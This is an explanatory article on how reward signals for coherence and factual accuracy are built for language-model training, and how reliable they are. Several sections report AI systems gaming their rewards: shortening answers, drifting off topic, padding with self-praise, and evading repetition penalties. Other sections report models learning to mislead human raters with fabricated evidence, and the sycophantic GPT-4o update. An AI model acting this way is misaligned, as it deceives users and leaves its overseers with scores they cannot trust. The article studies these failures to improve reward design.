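# Rewarding language models for coherent text without hallucination: how reliable the reward signal is

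## What is rewarded, what scores it, and what can go wrong

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of text, then train it further to answer questions usefully. Much of this later training uses rewards. The model writes an answer, an automatic system scores it, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Models trained this way write fluent, well-organised prose, but they also state false things just as fluently, a failure researchers call hallucination. Developers need a score that rises for accurate, well-ordered answers and falls for invented ones, but the scores they have only approximate this.

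### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy. The scorer is whatever assigns the numerical reward. It can be a reward model, which predicts how good people would find an answer; a second language model instructed to act as judge; a verifier, which compares an answer's statements with evidence; or a probe, which reads the policy's internal activity.

In each turn of the loop, the policy receives a prompt and writes an answer. It draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so a second attempt at the same prompt usually comes out different. The scorer assigns the answer a single number. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters, which number in the billions, to make the tokens of a high-scoring answer more probable and those of a low-scoring answer less probable.

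The reward score doesn't record why an answer received it. If one answer scores 0.8 because it is accurate and another scores 0.8 because the verifier misread a source, the update reinforces both equally.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set the pattern for much later work. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human examples, then trained a reward model to predict which of several outputs its human labellers would prefer, and finally used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on that reward model. The labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning is therefore powerful, and it pushes a model strongly towards whatever the reward measures.

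OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as its update rule. PPO typically runs a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to predict the score, and the update reinforces answers that beat the prediction. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) also describes how PPO limits each update by clipping the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. With a 20% limit, for example, making a good token more than 20% likelier in one update brings no further benefit.

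Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adopted, does without the critic. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage, the quantity that drives the update, is

advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Adding 0.2 to all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged. Overrating every answer equally therefore does no harm here, but a scorer that favors one kind of answer can do a lot. GRPO's objective also subtracts a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model it started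 as.

PPO and GRPO are online methods, meaning the scorer rates answers the policy has just written. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can work from a stored file of pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse, measuring both against the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) does this with a simple loss function and no reinforcement learning. An automatic scorer can still be used to select the pairs. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta did this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026). They had a model write ten answers to each prompt, ran an automatic fact-checker over all ten, and kept the pair with the widest gap in accuracy, provided the two were similar in length. Standard DPO then uses only which answer is better, not the size of the gap.

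Best-of-n doesn't require updating the policy. The policy writes n answers, the scorer ranks them, and the developer keeps the top one, either to show to a user or to use as a training example. Chen and colleagues used it for training, selecting the top-scoring of ten answers for their model to imitate before reinforcement learning began. The top answer has the highest sum of true quality and scoring error, so a larger n selects for bigger errors as well as better answers.

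### Coherence and two kinds of hallucination

Coherence is how well the sentences of a text fit together in order, reference and logic. *CoheSentia* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023), a collection of 500 machine-written stories with human ratings, uses the linguist Tanya Reinhart's account of coherence, which sets three conditions. Cohesion requires a formal link between sentences, through a shared reference or a connecting word. "John hid Bill's car keys. It was drunk" fails because "it" has nothing sensible to refer to. Consistency requires that the sentences could all be true together in some world, and relevance requires that they bear on the topic. *A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023) states that a text must meet all three.

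Text can be coherent but false, because the world it describes need not be the actual one. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, for novels about alienation and surrealism. The sentence is coherent, but Jon Fosse won the prize.

Models that have had no reward training can also produce text that is accurate in places but incoherent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model trained only on next-token prediction. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties, and ends by saying that 2009 began on a Thursday. A fair amount of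 the text is accurate, since Jeb Bush did govern Florida in 2006 and 2009 did begin on a Thursday, but most of it doesn't help complete the sentence. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training after next-token prediction, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms and stops.

In practice, judgments of coherence and hallucination overlap a little. Maimon and Tsarfaty let their raters call a sentence incoherent for several reasons, including that it conflicted with their own knowledge of the world. A coherence scorer trained on such ratings will also learn to check some facts, but only as reliably as the raters' knowledge allows.

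There are two kinds of hallucination, factual and faithfulness. A factual hallucination is a claim that conflicts with facts about the world or that the model made up. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the first contradiction and the second fabrication. The Murakami answer is a contradiction. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of fabrication in which a model describes the unusual collection of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. A faithfulness hallucination is a claim that the supplied document does not support. For example, a summary is unfaithful if it reports that a company exceeded analysts' expectations when the news article reports that it missed them.

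A claim can be true but unfaithful to its source. Bang and colleagues imagine a user who supplies a document placing the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the games took place. "Paris" is true, but it contradicts the document. This is why Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to name its reference source and state which source takes precedence when two conflict. A reward needs the same specification, because a scorer with the wrong reference will train the policy to give the wrong answer.

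Researchers disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. Bang and colleagues define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says the latest Summer Olympics were held in Tokyo, they would call the answer out of date, not hallucinated. Most other definitions would count it as a factual hallucination because it is false. In training, a verifier that searches the web will penalize the Tokyo answer, while a scorer that measures the model's own confidence may well accept it.

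*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a test of 827 questions in Arabic, instead defines hallucination by how the model presents its answer. A wrong answer presented as fact is a hallucination, while "I don't know" and wrong answers that express doubt count as errors. A model that replied "possibly Murakami, but I am not sure" would not be marked as hallucinating, which seems fair, since the reader has been warned. However, the annotators marked cautious answers as free of hallucination but marked answers with phrases such as "many people believe" as factual hallucinations. A reward that follows this rule closely would be sensitive to small changes in wording that leave the content just as wrong.

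### Why a biography needs a different scorer from a sum

For some tasks, a simple program can score the output. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with a key, or run code and check whether it produces the right result. These checks are accurate and easy to run, and much recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on tasks that allow them.

A request for someone's biography has no answer key. Thousands of different answers would be acceptable, each mixing dozens of statements, and the scorer has to find those statements before it can check them. People can do this, but slowly, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of about $4 for a human check of one long answer. Their own experiment set aside about 4,000 prompts for reinforcement learning and had the policy write four answers to each. By that estimate, checking the resulting 16,000 answers would cost about $64,000 for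 a single pass through the prompts with a small model. The checkers would also have to finish each batch before the next update could start. Using another language model as the judge is cheaper, but a model that checks statements without consulting sources is liable to hallucinate too.

Leaving factual accuracy out of the reward may make models hallucinate more. On six sets of questions requiring long factual answers, Chen and colleagues found that two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had hallucination rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than comparable models without the reasoning training. They suspect this is because the training rewarded maths and code and neglected accuracy elsewhere. That remains a hypothesis because the models in each pair may differ in other ways too.

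Because there is no answer key, developers build auxiliary scorers, separate systems that grade the model's answers. Some break an answer into claims and look for evidence for each, some use internal signals from the model being trained, and others rate qualities such as coherence that fact-checking doesn't measure.

### Proxy reward, over-optimisation and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that training uses to stand in for the quality developers want. Lambert calls the reward signal in this kind of training "at best a proxy objective". The score can be wrong, and training makes its errors matter more. Early on, score and quality tend to rise together, because the easiest way to raise the score is usually to give a better answer. Past some point, the score may keep rising while quality, measured by fresh human judgements or separate tests, levels off and then falls. Training beyond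 that point is called over-optimisation. The only sign may be that answers get worse in general, and Lambert lists verbosity, flattery of the user and rigidity among the symptoms. DPO has no explicit reward model, but it is probably not exempt. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports a slight late decline in one of its experiments and leaves open whether over-optimisation caused it.

Reward hacking is raising the score in a way the designers did not intend. It requires no cunning, because the policy can produce an odd kind of answer by chance, the scorer then overrates it, and the update makes that kind of answer more common. If the exploit is easy enough to find, this can happen early in training, long before anyone would worry about training for too long.

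When Chen and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy, they encountered two ways for a model to score well without giving a better answer. One is to write less. A single correct fact is far easier to produce than fifty without a mistake, and a scorer that measures only the proportion of correct claims gives both answers a perfect score. The other is to change the subject. In an early experiment, they asked their model "Who is Leon Wildes?". It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Nearly everything in the answer was true, but it contained only one fact about Wildes.

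### Three answers to one request

Suppose someone asks for a short biography of a little-known scientist, and the policy writes three answers. A verifier splits each answer into individual checkable statements, called claims, such as a date of birth, and looks for evidence for each one.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Unsupported | On topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 5 | All of it |
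| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | All of it |
| C | 40 | 38 | 2 | Only a small part |

The quantities are plausible. One test set that Chen and colleagues used has 183 requests for biographies of people whose names came from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, averaged about 10 supported claims per answer on this set, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 24.

Answer A reads like a biography, covering the scientist's education, posts and main discovery, but the verifier found no evidence for five of its statements. Those statements may be false, or they may be true but missing from the sources the verifier searched. Answer B gives only a profession and a nationality. Answer C opens with a few lines about the scientist and then moves on to the history of the field, almost all of it correct.

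Hardly any user would choose C, although it contains more supported claims than A and B together. The choice between A and B depends on what the user needs the text for. Someone starting on research, with time to check, would get far more from A. Someone about to print the text in a conference programme might prefer B's two safe sentences to A's twenty, of which five could be wrong, especially since nothing in A shows which ones.

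## Learning a reward from human judgements

There is no single correct way to write a biography, but people can read two versions and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to thousands of such choices. Raters miss a lot of hallucinations, and the model's scores reflect those oversights.

### From comparisons to a score

First the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and raters compare them in pairs. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) sampled four answers per question, which makes six pairs, and let raters declare a tie. Comparing is easier than grading, because one rater may give an answer 7 out of 10 and another may give it 5, even when both would choose the same answer.

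The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit that number to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score)).

In the earlier example of the little-known scientist's biographies, answer A made twenty statements, five of them unsupported, and answer B offered two safe sentences. If the reward model scores A at 1.8 and B at 0.6, the gap is 1.2, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.26 if the rater picked A and 1.46 if the rater picked B. The update widens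 the gap slightly if the rater picked A, but pushes the scores together more than three times as hard if the rater picked B.

When this training ends, developers usually freeze the reward model and use it to score answers during reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the last token of the answer receives the whole score and every earlier token receives zero. They also subtract a penalty at each token for KL divergence from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

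The formula depends only on the gap between two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score of 1.8 does not mean that an answer is accurate or even acceptable. If every answer to a question is invented, the best-written one still gets the highest score.

The size of a gap reflects how consistently raters prefer one answer, which can be a poor guide to how much the difference matters. For example, two biographies might be identical except for one date, which is right in the first and invented in the second. If one rater in ten checks the date and the others choose at random, the accurate biography wins 55% of the comparisons, which the formula converts to a gap of 0.2. If 80% of raters prefer the neater of two layouts, the gap is 1.4. A reward model that fitted both gaps and added them would score a neat biography with the invented date 1.2 points above a less neat, accurate one.

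### One overall score or several

A rater's overall preference doesn't record why they preferred an answer, so the reward model has to learn from many comparisons whether raters liked an answer for its accuracy, length or tone. Wu and colleagues instead asked raters to mark the faulty words in an answer and name the type of error, then trained a separate reward model for each of three error types. They also trained an ordinary reward model on overall preferences for comparison.

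The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from passages supplied with each question. A claim counted as a factual error if it was incorrect or unverifiable given those passages, so this kind of error is closest to a faithfulness hallucination.

| Reward model | Text that each score covers | Accuracy | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 69.6% | 0.3 |
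| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | One sentence | 77.8% | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 70.9% | 0.3 |
| Overall preference | Whole answer | 57.2% | Used alone |

Accuracy here means agreement with human labels. For missing information and overall preference, the model had to pick the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The overall preference model scored only a little higher. Wu and colleagues think this is because judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous than looking for one kind of error. Their raters also agreed more often about specific errors than about which answer was better.

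In this design, a single reward model detects irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, with 69.6% accuracy. Wu and colleagues examined 20 of its mistakes, and all 20 concerned whether some piece of background information was relevant. The accuracy figure therefore gives little idea of how well the model detects incoherence.

The relevance and factuality models give each stretch of text +1 if they detect no error in it and −1 if they do. The completeness model is fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula and outputs a number. With the weights above, a sentence that the factuality model marks as false subtracts 0.5 from the reward at that sentence's last token, so the update can make that specific sentence less likely.

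Human raters then checked the trained policies' answers to 200 test questions. Both kinds of training reduced factual errors, but training on the separate scores reduced them more. According to the factuality model, the share of error-free sentences was 74.9% before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after training on overall preference and 81.6% after training on the separate scores. This measure is biased towards the last policy, which was trained against that model, but the human raters ranked the three in the same order. Training on overall preference also increased irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, which training on the separate scores avoided.

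The gain in overall quality is much less certain. Raters preferred the separate-score policy's answer on 61 of the 200 questions and the other policy's on 49, with 90 ties, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Unlike the overall score, the separate scores distinguish types of error and locate each one. The question-answering experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. A smaller experiment on toxic text had only one type of error, so it tested the effect of location alone. One score for the whole text reduced average toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score after every sentence reduced it to 0.081.

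A developer who uses several scores has to choose a weight for each. Wu and colleagues held the factuality and completeness weights fixed and varied the relevance weight. The percentages below again come from the reward models themselves.

| Relevance weight | Answer length | Parts of sentences without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
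| 0.4 | 24% shorter | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | Baseline | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 11% longer | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

The longer answers had a smaller share of false sentences, probably because they took more of their content from the passages, and a sentence copied from a passage is faithful to it. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model altogether, answers became 76% longer and the policy copied large amounts of text. When they removed the factuality model instead, the policy tended to answer without using the passages and hallucinated far more.

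The factuality model also made many of its mistakes on sentences that rephrased a passage. Copying the passage avoids both real errors and these scoring mistakes, so training a policy on the model's scores rewards copying. Someone who wants a short explanation in plain language may be worse off as a result.

### Whether raters notice hallucinations

Wu and colleagues gave their raters the relevant passages. Many raters have to find their own evidence, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well they do it. Crowdworkers read summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group checked each text for ten types of error. A regression estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to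 answer lowered it most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the user's request did.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added a hidden instruction to some prompts, telling the model to write cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the three researchers carefully marked a subset to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the share of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

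| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked fewer answers as wrong than the researchers did in every row, and less than a quarter as many in the last two. They also got the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which had about twice as many as the cautious ones by the researchers' count. A reward model fitted to the crowdworkers' marks would teach a policy to sound confident, and the policy could hallucinate more while its score went up.

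The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent under three minutes on each pair. That left little time to look anything up, since they were also checking for several other types of error. They seem to have relied partly on a general impression. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer to a different prompt, they marked it down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although its statements were no less true.

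The researchers acknowledge that their own marks aren't an independent standard. The subset had 300 answers for each type of error, or roughly 60 per instruction, so two or three answers could account for the difference between 20.3% and 24.6%. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is too large to be explained by so few answers. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that a cautious tone makes a model more accurate.

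Hosking and colleagues looked for signs that training on human preferences had already made models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

### Training against raters who are easily convinced

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's general preferences between chatbots and one fitted to judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed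 two easy tests, which imitated how their raters checked programs.

Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced each output.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
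|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the setting with task-specific judgements, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

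The model invented evidence before and after training, but the later inventions were more convincing. On a question about the finances of open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong answer with fabricated statistics, and a rater accepted that answer because of them. Its arguments for false conclusions also became more coherent, as they contradicted themselves less often. With enough time, a reader could have caught many of these fabrications by checking the quotations against the passage. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

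As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and raters accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem. They also tried a type of probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write sabotaged code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

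A later check of the code weakened the study considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that neither reward model in the question task saw the passage. Both saw only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The training code also cut the policy's passages to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o examine the shortened passages, and it found that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. Without that information, the policy can't learn to be right and can raise its score only by being more persuasive.

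Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it near 50%. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, and the older model or the style of prompting may explain some of the rest. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two settings. They did find that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming prompts.

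The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that popular training software commonly shortens prompts and that companies without the computing power of the largest laboratories may well do the same. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents.

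That second argument has some force, because human raters often do judge answers without evidence, but it also narrows what the study can show. The human results still indicate that experienced readers with three minutes will accept most well-argued fabrications, but not how often ordinary RLHF produces them. The rerun suggests that accuracy may be easier for a policy to learn when it has access to the evidence. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they covered only two kinds of task, did not vary the raters' ability, and asked only whether each output was correct.

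### User ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Chatbot users also give ratings, which are cheaper and far more numerous than those of paid raters. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was trained with this feedback as an extra reward. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and telling them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

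The extra reward came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

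OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. It completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

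This resembles over-optimisation, except that the main fault was in how OpenAI combined several rewards. Testing the update on users was unlikely to expose a bias towards pleasing them, because their approval was also part of the reward. A model that agrees too readily may well confirm a user's false belief, but OpenAI reported no measurement of hallucination, so its account doesn't show how often that happened. OpenAI said it had mostly used its hallucination tests to track progress, and would now treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a release.

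### Raters with more time and evidence

Careful readers can find many of the errors that crowdworkers miss. With no hidden instruction, Hosking and colleagues marked factual errors in nearly five times as many answers as their crowdworkers did. They suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, or combining several raters' judgements more carefully.

Training readers and paying them for accuracy may not be enough to make their judgements reliable. Wen and colleagues gave 45 hired readers a practice round, dropped 10 of them, and paid $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The remaining 35 still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had produced the answer key for the same questions, which suggests that the readers made mistakes largely because they had too little time.

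Software can help raters use their time better. In 2024, Wen and colleagues listed language models that write critiques, argue opposing sides or generate test cases for programs. They noted that researchers had seldom tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors, which a hurried rater is most likely to miss.

Careful rating takes a lot of labour, and a reward model lets developers apply the ratings to answers that nobody has rated. Wu and colleagues' raters needed about six minutes per question, so the 2,800 or so examples behind their reward models took around 280 hours. Those judgements stay useful only while the policy's answers resemble the ones the raters saw. Wu and colleagues chose not to score ChatGPT's answers with their reward models, which they had fitted to a much smaller model's output, because the scores might not be reliable. A policy's answers also change during training,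 so developers may need to keep collecting new judgements.

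## Scoring coherence

A coherence scorer can learn without human ratings if developers train it to prefer published texts over copies with their sentences shuffled. Developers can also score coherence by asking a language model to grade a text against a rubric, or by counting faults such as repeated phrases. Wu and colleagues instead trained their reward model for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence on errors that people had marked.

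### Learning from sentence order

In 2018, language models often wrote sentences that made sense individually but not together. Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, tried to correct this in cooking recipes. Their scorer, a small neural network, reads a real recipe's sentences in order and then in reverse order, and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each reading. It was trained on about 110,000 recipes, without human ratings, to make the two vectors as different as possible.

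To score a new recipe, the network compares it with a reference that a person wrote for the same title and ingredients:

reward = similarity to the reference − similarity to the reference in reverse order.

A version that scored each sentence together with the few before it worked better than one score for the whole recipe.

Crowdworkers then compared 100 pairs of recipes, with three people judging each pair. The trained model's reward also included a measure of word overlap with the reference, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of sentence order. The crowdworkers said this model linked the steps better 136 times and chose the same model without reward training 113 times, with 51 ties, a lead that chance could produce. The order-trained model was slightly behind a model trained on word overlap alone, at 40% to 41%. In long recipes, where Bosselut and colleagues argue that the order reward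 helps most, it led by only 44.2% to 43.3%.

The policy also exploited the scorer. When the researchers trained it on the reward alone, without continuing ordinary next-word training, its entire recipe for chili grits was "Here." When they left out the comparison with the reversed reference, it wrote recipes such as "Serve." Even the better versions favoured stock steps. One strawberry pie recipe included baking although the shell was already baked, presumably because most pie recipes include that step.

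This reward needs a reference text for every prompt, which a developer won't have for most open-ended requests. In *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018) avoided this requirement by training discriminators, networks that tell good examples from bad, on hotel and restaurant reviews. The coherence discriminator receives the first five sentences of a review and a candidate for the next five. It is trained to score the real continuation higher than one from another review, and higher than the real one with its sentences shuffled. A second discriminator scores how well neighbouring sentences fit together.

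Given a complaint about an overpriced hotel with a shared bathroom, the discriminator scored the real continuation, about uncomfortable beds and incompetent staff, at +0.37 and a cheerful passage from another review at −0.20. It ranked the real continuation of a hotel review above 100 false ones 26% of the time, which is far better than guessing but still wrong in most cases.

Human judges rated the trained model's reviews more coherent than the untrained model's in 37% of judgments and less coherent in 32%, and were neutral in the rest. Cho and colleagues had first removed judges who chose the model's text over human writing more than 40% of the time, suspecting that they were answering carelessly. Some of those judges may have actually liked the model's text, and it isn't clear how removing them affected the result.

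Both coherence networks treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, so scrambling the words within a sentence leaves the score unchanged, and readability has to come from other training. Both teams mixed in ordinary next-word training, and Cho and colleagues' second discriminator was also trained to reject sentences with scrambled words.

### Counting repetition

A penalty for repetition is much simpler and can work surprisingly well. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts rate news summaries from 16 systems, then compared the experts' rankings of the systems with those from various automatic measures. Most measures agreed least with the experts on coherence. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap with a human summary, had a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The share of repeated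 words had a correlation of −0.38, so systems that repeated themselves tended to get lower coherence ratings. Only one measure had a stronger correlation with coherence, at 0.40. These figures are rough because there were so few systems.

### Language models as judges

A language model can assess order and logic as well as repetition. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a definition of coherence, had it write the evaluation steps, and asked for a score from 1 to 5. Whole-number scores produce many ties, so G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability GPT-4 assigns to it. If GPT-4 gives 3 a probability of 30%, 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 10%, the result is 3.8.

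On individual summaries from SummEval, the coherence scores that G-Eval produced with GPT-4 had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.13 for ROUGE-L. UniEval, a much smaller model trained to evaluate text, reached 0.575, so GPT-4's larger size improved the correlation very little.

G-Eval also gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than summaries by freelance writers, even when human judges preferred the writers' summaries. Liu, Iter and colleagues warn that using such scores as a reward could make models fit their own criteria for good writing. By contrast, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a comparison of stories written for sequences of film images, in which human stories had the highest combined score on five automatic coherence metrics. Training could therefore move a model towards human writing or away from it, depending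 on the scorer.

Later judges don't agree with people much better, although the texts differ too much for a strict comparison. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini how smoothly a model had filled a gap in a story. Its coherence scores for 300 completions correlated with human scores at 0.55 to 0.59. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a judge rated 360 whole dialogues about programming. Its agreement with people was 0.51 for coherence and 0.70 for naturalness, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge was better at comparing systems. When people rated two systems significantly differently, it put them in the same order 84% of the time.

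The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports a similar pattern for stories. Language models rank story-writing systems much as people do, but their ratings of individual stories match human ratings only moderately or weakly. This matters for training because GRPO compares several answers by one policy to the same prompt, and a judge that can distinguish good systems from bad ones may still be unable to identify the best of four similar stories.

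The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the score. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges with paraphrased instructions, and consistency fell most for coherence, by 0.18, compared with 0.03 for relevance. More than half of the coherence effect disappeared when ratings were reduced to "four or above" and "below four". A developer could use that coarser score to get a steadier reward, but it would not distinguish a competent answer from an excellent one.

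People, too, struggle to judge very long texts. For *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), annotators rated machine-written books averaging 49,000 words, based on five sampled passages from each. Their agreement on coherence and other qualities was only 0.17, where 1 is perfect, though 70% of ratings were within one point of each other. The results in *From Personas to Plot* (2026) are more encouraging. Researchers checked comments by two recent model judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, on stories of 20 and 100 pages, and found most of the comments justified. But it is easier to agree with a comment than to reach the same judgement independently, and a judge whose comments are all sound can still miss a contradiction between passages 60 pages apart.

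### What policies do to raise a writing score

Recent experiments on creative and long-form writing mostly reward overall quality, so they test coherence only indirectly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested scorers of this kind on 1,800 pairs of texts with no grammatical errors, factual mistakes or differences in length. Standard reward models picked the text people preferred only 52.7% of the time, while models that wrote out their reasoning first did so 81.8% of the time. The standard models may have been relying on the cues that the researchers removed, including length, which a policy can easily change.

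In *RLMR* (2025), a policy trained only on a writing reward model had the highest reward scores of the methods compared. But its answers grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens, and it became worse at following instructions because overlong answers break word limits.

Some of the added text praises the answer itself. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes policies that finish a piece of writing and then append an explanation of its merits, because the reward model scores such explanations highly. After training with an ordinary reward model, these explanations averaged 417 in length, and whole responses averaged 1,872. With a scorer that compares answers in pairs and writes a critique, the averages were 58 and 1,292. The two scorers differ in more than the use of pairs, and the training algorithm also changed, so the result doesn't establish which change helped. *UniCreative* (2026) also favours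 paired comparison as a defence against padding.

A policy can also evade repetition penalties. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) penalised overlapping sentences and repeated phrases but also rewarded length. The policy sometimes met the length target by repeating earlier passages with slight changes of wording, which the penalties missed. The reward model also gave slightly higher scores to text with sophisticated-sounding terms, which a policy can add without improving the argument.

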